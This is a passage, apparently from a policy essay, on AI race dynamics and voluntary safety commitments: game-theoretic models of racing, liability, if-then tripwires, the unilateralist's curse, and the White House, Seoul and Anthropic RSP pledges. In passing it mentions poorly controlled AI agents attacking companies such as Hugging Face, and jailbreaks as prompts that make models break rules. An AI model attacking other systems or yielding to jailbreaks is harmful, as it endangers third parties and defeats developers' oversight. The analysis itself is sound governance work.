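| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in all three rows. When there are two teams, more knowledge also makes it more dangerous. Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own skill and μ is high, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats many others. When both enmity and μ are low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's skill than if they know only their own.

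*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the number of competitors matters. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when there are more firms, a larger share of the same total goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Firms in this position have a strong reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

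Armstrong and colleagues' result on knowledge is an argument against developers publishing their progress, as OpenAI did with its perplexity scores, but it comes from a model in which teams choose their safety levels once and have no agreement to protect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Publishing progress could therefore help sustain an agreement between developers, but intensify the race if they have none.

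### How much a common rule might change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the gap between racing and coordinating. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research, chooses a constant share for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later stage less dangerous, so delay can save lives.

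A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all of them. If they survive, each has a business and one wins a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5, but doesn't guarantee it.

Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, before a developer would accept it. Under a rule that slows all three developers equally, the required reduction is 0.25 percent, because delay only postpones their profits and doesn't affect who wins the prize. A developer deciding alone would require about 8.3 percent: 0.25 percentage points for postponed profits, 0.5 because it bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and 7.5 because its rivals would be more likely to win.

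| | Computing power for capability research | Length of period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The ideal common rule stops almost all capability research for years. If governments would tolerate only one year of delay, the rule would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

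In this model, a voluntary pledge to keep to the ideal pace fails for the same reason that the two firms skip the virus test. At that pace, one more month of delay lowers the hazard by only 0.25 percent, far less than the 8.3 percent a developer would demand, so each developer would speed up again. If one kept its pledge anyway, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as under a rule that bound all three.

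Gan applies this to the White House accord, which requires audits but sets no limit on speed. If audits led every developer to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, developers would respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Gan concludes that audits can lower the risk without slowing the race. A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a lot for an audit to achieve, and the model doesn't address whether real audits would increase safety effort that much.

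### The assumptions behind these numbers

None of Gan's figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research and sets the strength of competition for the prize to produce that figure, so the prize's large role is partly built into the model. Removing the prize's dependence on speed closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and coordination if Gan makes that change first, but only 39 percent if each developer already bears all the danger it adds.

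The benefit of a common rule also depends heavily on how dangerous full-speed development is. If it carries a 25 percent risk, the rule lowers that to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. If the risk were below about 12 percent, the developers would devote more than half their computing power to capability research even if speed had no effect on the prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers put the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the figure for full-speed development should be higher than a general estimate.

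The argument also depends on extra time helping safety research, and there is still little evidence from real developers that it does. If safety knowledge didn't accumulate, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development.

Gan's model and *Racing to the Precipice* both include a large advantage from arriving first. Askell and colleagues doubt that this advantage always exists. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from the leader's mistakes, and in some industries this is worth more than being first. In the two-firm example, d is small when the first-mover advantage is small, and the remaining problem is mostly free riding.

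### Do liability, customers and reputation already reward care?

Most companies don't sell products they know to be dangerous, even when they would like to release them sooner. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a car without working brakes, which nobody would pay much for. A company that hurts people may also lose lawsuits and damage its reputation. If these pressures are strong enough, developers will develop AI carefully without a pact.

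In the two-firm example, liability can deter a firm from skipping the test. Suppose a court makes a firm that skips it pay for the harm to outsiders in any resulting accident. Skipping is worth 6 to the firm and causes an accident 5 percent of the time, so damages above 120 would make skipping unprofitable. But if the firm could pay only 100 before going bankrupt, its expected damages would be only 5, so it would still skip. Askell and colleagues also point out that a company has little reason to care about losses beyond what it can pay.

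Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar threshold in a different kind of race. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of cases in which firms race even though their expected payoff, including the risk, is negative. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains that the loss from a misaligned system falls on leader and follower alike, so it cancels out when a firm compares leading with following. Liability that falls only on the leader does change that comparison, and in a winner-takes-all race it eliminates the region once it reaches twice the shared loss. Smaller liability still deters somewhat. Tan thinks the method works best for disasters that are severe but survivable, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, since no court would be left to award damages after an existential one.

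*Racing to the Precipice* has no liability, since a disaster is equally bad for every team. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, only the careless team suffers a setback. Perfect liability would bring the real world closer to the second model, but only for harms that a court could trace to one company.

Customers could also solve the problem. If they paid 3 more for a tested model, the net cost of the test would fall from 6 to 3. If few of them left for an untested rival, the competitive gain might fall from 5 to 1. Running the test would then cost a firm 4 in total and save it 5, so both firms would run it. However, customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex AI system, and the people it harms may not be customers. A shared rule would help customers by making test results comparable.

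Reputation protects the public less when outsiders blame the whole industry for one company's accident. Careful companies then share the damage, so it counts as part of the loss of 100 in the example and the temptation remains. Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure together have raised the minimum standard, so the experience of other industries partly supports the case for binding rules.

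Fudenberg and Koh give the best formal argument that developers might restrain themselves. Two firms can change their speed at any time and see each other's progress, while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, which they express as a single "effective hazard" rate, compares with two thresholds:

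- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The middle range exists because of rivalry, and it would disappear if β were 0. In the top range, racing is so dangerous that a firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

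This contradicts Gan's conclusion about voluntary restraint, mainly because the developers in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period and can't respond when a rival speeds up. Whether the threat of a response can sustain a real agreement depends on how quickly companies notice a breach. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down only to protect their own profits, so they would race if a disaster were small compared with those profits, even if it were terrible for everyone else.

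All these models also assume that developers agree about how dangerous AI is and how much a precaution helps. A developer that doubts the virus test might set e at zero for it. It would then expect to pay no damages for skipping the test, no matter how much a court could award.

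## When is it reasonable to accept a rule one thinks ineffective?

A developer that doubts a rule may still think it does some good. Suppose the second firm in the two-firm example thinks the virus test lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points at each firm that runs it, while the first firm still thinks the reduction is 5 points. If both run the test, the second firm expects to save 4 and spend 6, a net loss of 2. The first firm expects to save 10 and spend 6, a net gain of 4.

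Even if the firm that doubts the test were sure the other would comply, it would still prefer neither firm running the test to both running it. It therefore needs a reason to sign other than the accidents it expects the test to prevent.

### Paying the doubter or trading rules

The believer gains more from the pact than the doubter loses, so it can compensate the doubter and still benefit. If it gives the doubter something worth t, the believer is left with 4 − t and the doubter with t − 2. Both do better than without a pact as long as t is between 2 and 4. The compensation doesn't have to be money, and a cash payment between rivals might draw scrutiny from competition authorities. The believer could instead run part of the test for the doubter or give it testing software, and a government that wanted the rule could do the same.

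With only two firms, the believer cannot profitably pay a doubter that thinks the test does nothing to join, because the doubter would lose more by joining (6) than the believer would gain. Payment becomes easier with more believers. If the same numbers hold for five developers, each of the four believers saves 5 when the fifth runs the test, so they could cover its cost of 6 by paying 1.5 each. If the fifth also wanted 5 for the business it could win by skipping the test, they would pay 2.75 each and still gain. But each of the four would rather let the other three pay, so the free-riding problem returns.

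The firms also have to agree on an amount. The doubter would like a payment close to 4 and the believer one close to 2, and if both hold out they get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, which deals with bargaining between AI systems and between their developers, calls this a mixed-motive coordination problem. Even clever negotiators can fail to solve it, for example if one has committed to rejecting any offer it considers unfair. Repeated bargaining can make agreement harder, since turning down a decent deal now may win a better one next time. The article suggests that it is easier to agree while nobody can tell who will gain most from which terms, which is a reason to negotiate early.

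Paying doubtful firms to sign also rewards them for exaggerating their doubt. A firm that privately thought the test worked could claim to estimate the test's effect at 2 points and collect a payment of 3 for signing a pact that was already worth 4 to it.

The firms could avoid payments by adding a second rule on which their beliefs are reversed. Suppose this rule requires better protection against the theft of models and also costs each firm 6. The second firm thinks it lowers the chance of an accident by 5 points per firm, and the first firm thinks 2. Each firm then expects to gain 4 from the rule it believes in and lose 2 on the other:

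| Deal | What the first firm expects | What the second firm expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virus test alone | 4 | −2 |
| Virus test and a payment of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Virus test and theft rule | 2 | 2 |

These are only expectations, and the two firms can't both be right about the same rule. Both gain 8 from the package if each rule works as well as its supporter thinks, but both lose 4 if each works only as well as its doubter thinks. So everyone's willingness to sign a package is not evidence that any of its rules work. The payment has the same weakness, because if the doubter is right about the test, the believer loses 2 on the pact and another 3 on the payment.

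### Reasons that don't depend on the test working

Suppose the doubting developer is right that the test has no effect on risk. The developer could still have reasons to sign, although some are much weaker than they look.

Fear of a worse law is still a good reason for a developer to accept a test that does nothing. If running the test costs the developer 6, and refusing brings a 40 percent chance of an equally useless law that costs it 20, it expects to lose 8 by refusing and only 6 by accepting. The argument is equally strong whatever the test measures, which makes it a poor one from the public's point of view, because the law that the pledge prevents might have worked.

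Signing can also backfire on a company that hopes to keep a rule out of the law, because its pledge may help the rule become law. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the first safety frameworks in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, thinks governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. As evidence, he notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the most promising regulation so far largely requires developers to have such a framework. Anthropic (2026) makes a similar claim about laws in California and New York and the European code of practice.

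A developer may also sign to win trust. If it keeps a promise it would rather break, outsiders learn something about its reliability, regardless of what the test measures. But the developer knows they would be wrong to conclude that its models are safe because they passed.

Another reason to sign is that a common test makes rivals' conduct visible, because each developer has to tell somebody which models it is about to release and when. Inspectors who visit a rival for the virus test could also give firms the confidence in one another that an assurance game requires, which could help them keep other agreements. But a useless test is an expensive way to give inspectors access, and a plain duty to report would cost less.

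Finally, running the test builds capacity, meaning trained staff, secure facilities and departments that know how to work together. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required strong protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Karnofsky says this involved everyone from researchers to the people handling customer complaints. He thinks some of the skills will help against other kinds of misuse, but is unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort. If the test is useless, the capacity has value only if somebody later replaces the test with a better one that needs the same people and equipment. A doubter that signs for this reason should ask for a fixed date for the parties to review the test.

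### Agreements that depend on evidence

Developers could also try to settle the disagreement before they sign, but discussion may not be enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. Long discussions and a lot of new information didn't change their beliefs dramatically.

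People who disagree about what will happen can still agree on what to do in each case. In *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen*, Harvard's Program on Negotiation advises each side to describe what it expects, negotiate the consequences of both forecasts, and put both in the contract. In one example, a teenager promises to pay for her phone by babysitting, and her parents can agree on condition that she works in the family business if she misses a payment. If she means what she says, she loses nothing by accepting the condition, so her reaction helps her parents judge her sincerity. A developer that claims its models are nowhere near dangerous can show its sincerity in the same way, by accepting strict duties that apply only if the models turn out to be dangerous.

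Karnofsky described a version of this for AI in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards ready if a model reaches a capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, and to delay the model if they aren't. In his main example, a model crosses the tripwire if it could guide a malicious person without relevant expertise to a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only if determined users reliably fail to get such help from the released version, and must store the model where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it.

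A rule that requires safeguards only if a model crosses a tripwire can appeal to developers with very different expectations, without either having to persuade the other about the danger. Suppose the evaluations cost 1 and the safeguards cost 20. A developer that sees a 5 percent chance of its next model crossing the tripwire expects to pay 2 in total. One that sees an 80 percent chance expects to pay 17 but thinks the safeguards are worth the money.

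They do have to agree on how to tell whether a model has crossed the tripwire, and the fifth developer's doubt makes this difficult. The ideal experiment would have novices try to make a real weapon with the model's help, but nobody can responsibly run it. According to the Carnegie Endowment essay, most evaluators therefore use much easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that can't answer the questions probably can't guide a novice either, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it can, which is the fifth developer's complaint about the virus test.

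Anthropic ran into this problem with its own framework of if-then commitments. When its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It introduced the stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution and supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it couldn't be sure that it had crossed one.

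*A Matter of Interpretation* (Grant, Kline and Quiggin, 2009) models how this kind of ambiguity affects a contract. Rowena and Colin draw a card that may be white, black or red. A black card leaves Colin with 3 and Rowena with 1, a red card does the reverse, and a white card gives each of them 2. They dislike risk, so they agree that whoever gets 3 will pay the other 1. But Colin sees only the top half of the card and Rowena only the bottom half, and one card in the pack is white at the top and black at the bottom. When that card is drawn, they honestly disagree, because Rowena sees black and expects a payment while Colin sees white and thinks he owes nothing. If they can foresee such disputes, they may sign a contract that covers less of the risk, or no contract at all.

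Model evaluations often produce results that the parties can interpret differently. The parties could instead use a cruder condition that everyone reads the same way, such as the amount of computing power used in training, though it would be a weaker guide to danger. They could also agree in advance on which side prevails if a result is unclear. For example, the fifth developer could run the virus test for a year while outsiders study whether models with higher scores really help novices more. If the study finds no difference, the rule lapses. If the study is inconclusive or late, the contract determines whether the rule continues. The developers would then have to agree on who bears the burden of proof, which might be no easier, since an inconclusive result is quite likely.

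A severe consequence can also distort the test that triggers it. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to find that its models lacked the capabilities at the next thresholds, because its framework would otherwise have required it to pause or slow down alone. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that such an incentive could give outsiders a misleading picture of the risk. A developer that judges its own tests is therefore poorly suited to an if-then agreement with severe consequences.

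Anthropic responded in February 2026 by separating what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also began to publish regular risk reports, which Karnofsky thinks it can write more honestly because a bad finding no longer triggers a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company thereby abandoned a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Both descriptions are fair, because removing the consequence makes the evidence more trustworthy but also leaves the if-then commitment without a required response to a bad finding.

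### When one firm can block a rule

A developer that doubts a rule should make its own estimate of the rule's value, but it should also consider what the other firms' disagreement implies about that estimate, especially if the rule can't take effect without the developer's agreement.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any member can act alone and everyone wants what is best for all. In one example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one has a more optimistic estimate and goes ahead. The decision always falls to the most optimistic member, so the larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody acts on a mistake. This is the unilateralist's curse. It resembles a problem in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder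 who most overestimated the item's value.

The same thing happens in reverse when any member can block an action, as with a treaty that every signatory has to ratify. The decision then falls to the most pessimistic member. If each of N firms has a probability p of wrongly rejecting a needed rule, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one rejects it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With five firms and p at 10 percent, this comes to 41 percent. If the firms decide by majority, at least three have to make the mistake, and that happens only 0.9 percent of the time. So a rule that needs everyone's consent would fail almost half the time, even if every firm were well-meaning and right nine times out of ten. (Unanimity is better at stopping useless rules. If each firm has a 10 percent chance of wrongly accepting one, all five do so only once in 100,000 cases.)

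As remedies, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the firms share their evidence, or that each firm correct its own estimate by supposing that its vote is decisive and therefore that all the others disagree with it. In one of their examples, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but one of four people should act only if the estimate is a full standard deviation above zero. A firm that can block a rule should be equally slow to block it. If firms can't be expected to make this correction, they can vote and follow the result without changing their minds, a policy they summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". This policy suits a doubting developer quite well, since it can run the virus test and keep publishing its criticisms.

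However, the case for following the majority depends heavily on the errors being independent. AI developers often rely on the same benchmarks and the same few outside evaluators, so a flaw in one of these could mislead all of them at once. Suppose each firm still has a 10 percent chance of error, but some of that chance comes from a flaw common to all five:

| Source of each firm's errors | At least one firm errs | A majority errs |
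| --- | --- | --- |
| All independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half from a common flaw | 28% | 5.1% |
| All from a common flaw | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, a majority vote is no better than asking one firm.

Whether the firms judged independently also matters to a firm that disagrees with all the others. Suppose it starts out thinking that the virus test is as likely to be useful as useless, and that each firm judges such questions correctly 90 percent of the time. It concludes that the test is useless, but the other four conclude that it is useful. If all five judged independently, the odds are 729 to 1 that the doubter is wrong. If the other four merely read the same report and believed it, they count as one opinion, and the odds are even. Before it gives way, the doubter should therefore find out how the others reached their view, and defer far more if they ran four separate trials than if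 they all cited the same benchmark.

Self-interest is another source of shared error. In the model, everyone acts for the common good, but in practice every developer saves money by rejecting a costly rule, so four of them rejecting one is weak evidence that it is useless. Their judgement counts for more when four accept a rule against their obvious interest, unless they expect it to hurt a smaller rival. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the question of who should have a vote. The people who would suffer from an accident have a claim to one, but a firm that intends to ignore the result arguably doesn't.

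The strongest objection to this deference is historical. Many advances came from people who ignored the majority, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that it isn't clear whether their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites this admission against them. Their answer to the objection is partly that people remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and partly that earlier societies were already too conformist, so the curse may have offset the conformity.

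Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. The curse matters most where no later stage will catch a mistake, as with new technologies, badly regulated industries and rare disasters. Armstrong puts future AI in all of these groups. For a safety rule, this suggests comparing how easily others could correct each kind of error. If the parties can repeal a useless test after a year, wrongly accepting it wastes a year's work, but wrongly blocking a needed test could lead to an accident that nobody can undo.

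### The case for refusing

A developer has better reasons to refuse than the cost of the test. One is that the test may give false assurance. If people relax because models have passed a useless test, they may end up less safe than without it. Suppose customers drop some of their own checks, and this raises the chance of an accident by 3 points for each firm that runs the test. If both firms run it, each loses 12, with 6 from the cost of the test and 6 from the extra accidents. Few people would rely on a test that one company had chosen for itself, but a test that all the leading developers run looks like an established standard. By joining, the doubter adds to the false assurance and endorses a claim it thinks is false.

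As with alignment tests, the best reply is to count only bad results, so that a reassuring score brings no certificate, no exemption from other checks and no faster release. The doubter could also publish its objections next to its score. These measures limit the damage, but they can't stop a journalist or a customer from reading "passed" as "safe". If the doubter has evidence that people do become less careful for this reason, it is objecting that the rule does harm, and the others need to address that objection now.

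Another reason to refuse is that the test takes effort away from better methods. Suppose the developer's own method lowers the chance of an accident by 8 percentage points, the shared test lowers it by 2, and staff have time for only one. The rule then makes an accident 6 points more likely at that firm. Something like this may have happened with security at Anthropic. To meet the standard in its framework, the company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a model. Karnofsky worries that it neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. He also thinks that people who find a requirement unreasonable tend to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose.

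He was defending his own decision to loosen the framework, so he had a reason to stress its drawbacks. But he also believes the old framework led to protection against jailbreaks that Anthropic wouldn't otherwise have achieved, so this kind of requirement can prompt new effort as well as divert existing effort. Equivalent compliance suits a developer that has a better method and can show that it works, but it doesn't help one that just thinks its staff could do something more useful. The other developers could reasonably ask that developer to hire more staff, or make the test less work to run.

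The last objection is that a shared test can lead every firm to make the same mistake. Suppose five developers are checking for a certain danger, and any single test has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If they all use the same test, there is a 20 percent chance that they all miss the danger. If they use five independent tests, that chance falls to 0.03 percent.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the developers share their results. With five separate tests, there is also a 67 percent chance that at least one developer misses the danger, and one unsafe release may be enough to cause an accident. The developers are safer with the shared test if they keep their results to themselves, but much safer with five different tests if the first to find a danger warns the rest. The natural compromise is to make the shared test a minimum, let each developer add another method, and require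 all of them to report what they find. A developer that doubts the shared test and argues for variety should therefore be willing to share its findings with its rivals, though it may object to that more than to running the test.

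## How well have promises without penalties bound AI developers?

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House, among other things, to share what they learned about dangerous AI abilities with one another and with governments. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody could fine a company that did nothing to keep its promises. AI companies have since made several more promises of this kind. How they acted afterwards is some evidence of whether a developer will follow a shared rule that nobody enforces.

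### The White House commitments of 2023

The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have people attack their models in search of flaws (known as red-teaming), share information about risks, guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report what their models could and couldn't do, research the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

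The July version of the promises covered only models more powerful than any then released. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out at the time that this exempted existing systems such as GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best model, which brought in companies well behind the frontier.

The promises were also loosely worded. Companies promised to "advance privacy" and to protect children, without saying how much of either would be enough. The Batch's *ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI* called most of the points vague enough that both sides could declare success even if the companies did little new. A developer with doubts could have signed easily. The fifth developer, for example, would have had to give significant attention to biological risks in its red-teaming, but could have done so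 without asking its model any questions from the virus test.

### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. For red-teaming, they asked separately whether a company tested its models internally, brought in outside testers, and covered every danger on the White House's list. They had to decide for themselves what counted as proof. For instance, they counted a company as having "empowered" its trust and safety team if it publicly identified the team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

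Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 decisions and settled the rest with their colleagues. Two people scoring at random would agree about half the time, so this rate isn't very high. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

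OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 percent, and the other nine scored between 37 and 53. The average was 53 percent, but it varied a lot by commitment:

| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
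| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

(The paper also gives 23 percent for the last of these. The two averages differ only in whether Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets no marks or full marks.)

The 92 percent is misleading, because a company that made no image or audio models got full credit for marking their output. That credit was worth four of the 30 indicators, or 13 percentage points of its total score. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 84 percent, still the highest for any commitment.

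Some of the other easy marks were for things companies had their own reasons to do. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. All sixteen got credit for joining a forum for sharing safety practices, because the researchers counted membership of a large consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute direct access to their models, and only they had tested for every danger on the list.

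A low score means that the researchers found too little public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its word. The companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments. Security is the hardest case, since a company that described its defences in full would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had published enough to meet each security indicator, so the others could probably have said more.

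A high score can also overstate what a company has done. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something that worked against it. Meta got the mark for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers were stricter with companies that simply declared success. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws, but got no mark because it didn't say they covered its AI systems.

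Above all, the scores don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places, but companies that already cared about safety may have been more likely to join.

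### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including several from outside the United States, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, a promise much easier to check than anything in the 2023 list. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

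Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, reported that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, and that Google DeepMind updated its existing one. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023. At least eight of the sixteen signatories therefore met the deadline, and there may have been more, since Wildeford was only giving examples. METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025, but two belonged to Magic and Nvidia, which weren't signatories. That puts the number that met the deadline between eight and ten. Ten months after the deadline, six signatories still had no framework that METR counted.

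Five of these companies published their frameworks around the same summit, which probably wouldn't have happened if they had written them purely for their own reasons. This timing is some of the better evidence that a promise without a penalty can change behaviour. Anyone could see whether a company had published, and the summit guaranteed an audience of governments and journalists.

Publishing a document is easier, though, than meeting the promise's requirements for its contents. A third of the policies METR compared had no conditions for halting development, so a company could meet the deadline with a framework that never required it to stop.

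### What if rivals don't follow?

A company loses the most by keeping a promise to stop when a rival is close behind and hasn't made the same promise. It can then withdraw the promise. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in early 2025, and Wildeford reports that it cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. This promise was about customers rather than safety evaluations, but it shows how easily a company can publicly abandon a commitment.

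Other developers have written exceptions into their promises. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

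A clause like this could help uphold a rule, provided that rivals can see a breach and respond quickly by relaxing it too. In the two-firm example, a firm gets 10 by skipping the virus test as long as its rival keeps running it. But if the rival is sure to notice and drop the test too, the firm gets 0, so it does better to follow the rule and get 4.

The threat has no effect on a firm that doubts the rule. The doubter that thought the test lowered the chance of an accident by only 2 points expected a payoff of −2 if both firms ran the test and 0 if neither did, so it would welcome its rival's use of the clause.

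OpenAI's reasoning also fits some dangers better than others. If one company's model will help anybody make a virus, another company's refusal achieves less, because the same person can ask the first model. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own agents any less likely to attack a company like Hugging Face. Each developer with poor control of its agents is a separate source of accidents, so a second developer that relaxes its safeguards adds to the total risk. OpenAI judges for itself whether the added risk is meaningful, but it has promised to acknowledge publicly when it uses the clause, so outsiders should at least know when that happens.

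### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, which committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. The promise was never quite unconditional, and a later version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the American government to act.

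Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The world might then be less safe than if the careful developer had continued. A second reason is the pressure to find that models were below the next threshold, which Karnofsky complained about, and a third is that the biology tests gave ambiguous results.

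Mowshowitz still considered this an abandoned promise, and *Racing to the Precipice* suggests a further problem with what remains of it. In that model, the leader skimps on safety when a rival is close behind. A promise to pause only with a comfortable lead therefore applies mainly when pausing would sacrifice little, and lapses when the race is close and the temptation to skimp is greatest.

Anthropic could answer that promising to pause is pointless because a pause in a close race achieves nothing. Gan's model gives some reason to doubt this. When one of its three developers kept to a slow pace alone, the probability of catastrophe still fell by about a quarter as much as it did under a common rule. But Gan's developers are all equally careful. If Anthropic is right that it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, pausing could cancel some or all of that gain. The disagreement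 depends largely on whether Anthropic is more careful, which outsiders can't easily judge because much of the evidence they would need is confidential.

Anthropic's rule on pausing is the closest case on record to a developer doubting a burdensome rule. Anthropic came to think that pausing alone would do little to reduce risk, and it changed the rule. It did so openly and gave its reasons, which is better than quietly ignoring the policy. However, a rule doesn't bind a developer in the sense that matters here if it lasts only until the developer stops believing in it.

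### The White House accord

By September 2026 the incidents with AI agents had put voluntary promises back on the agenda. The accord that six companies signed on 29 September bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its terms. It has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that it doesn't hack into other systems.
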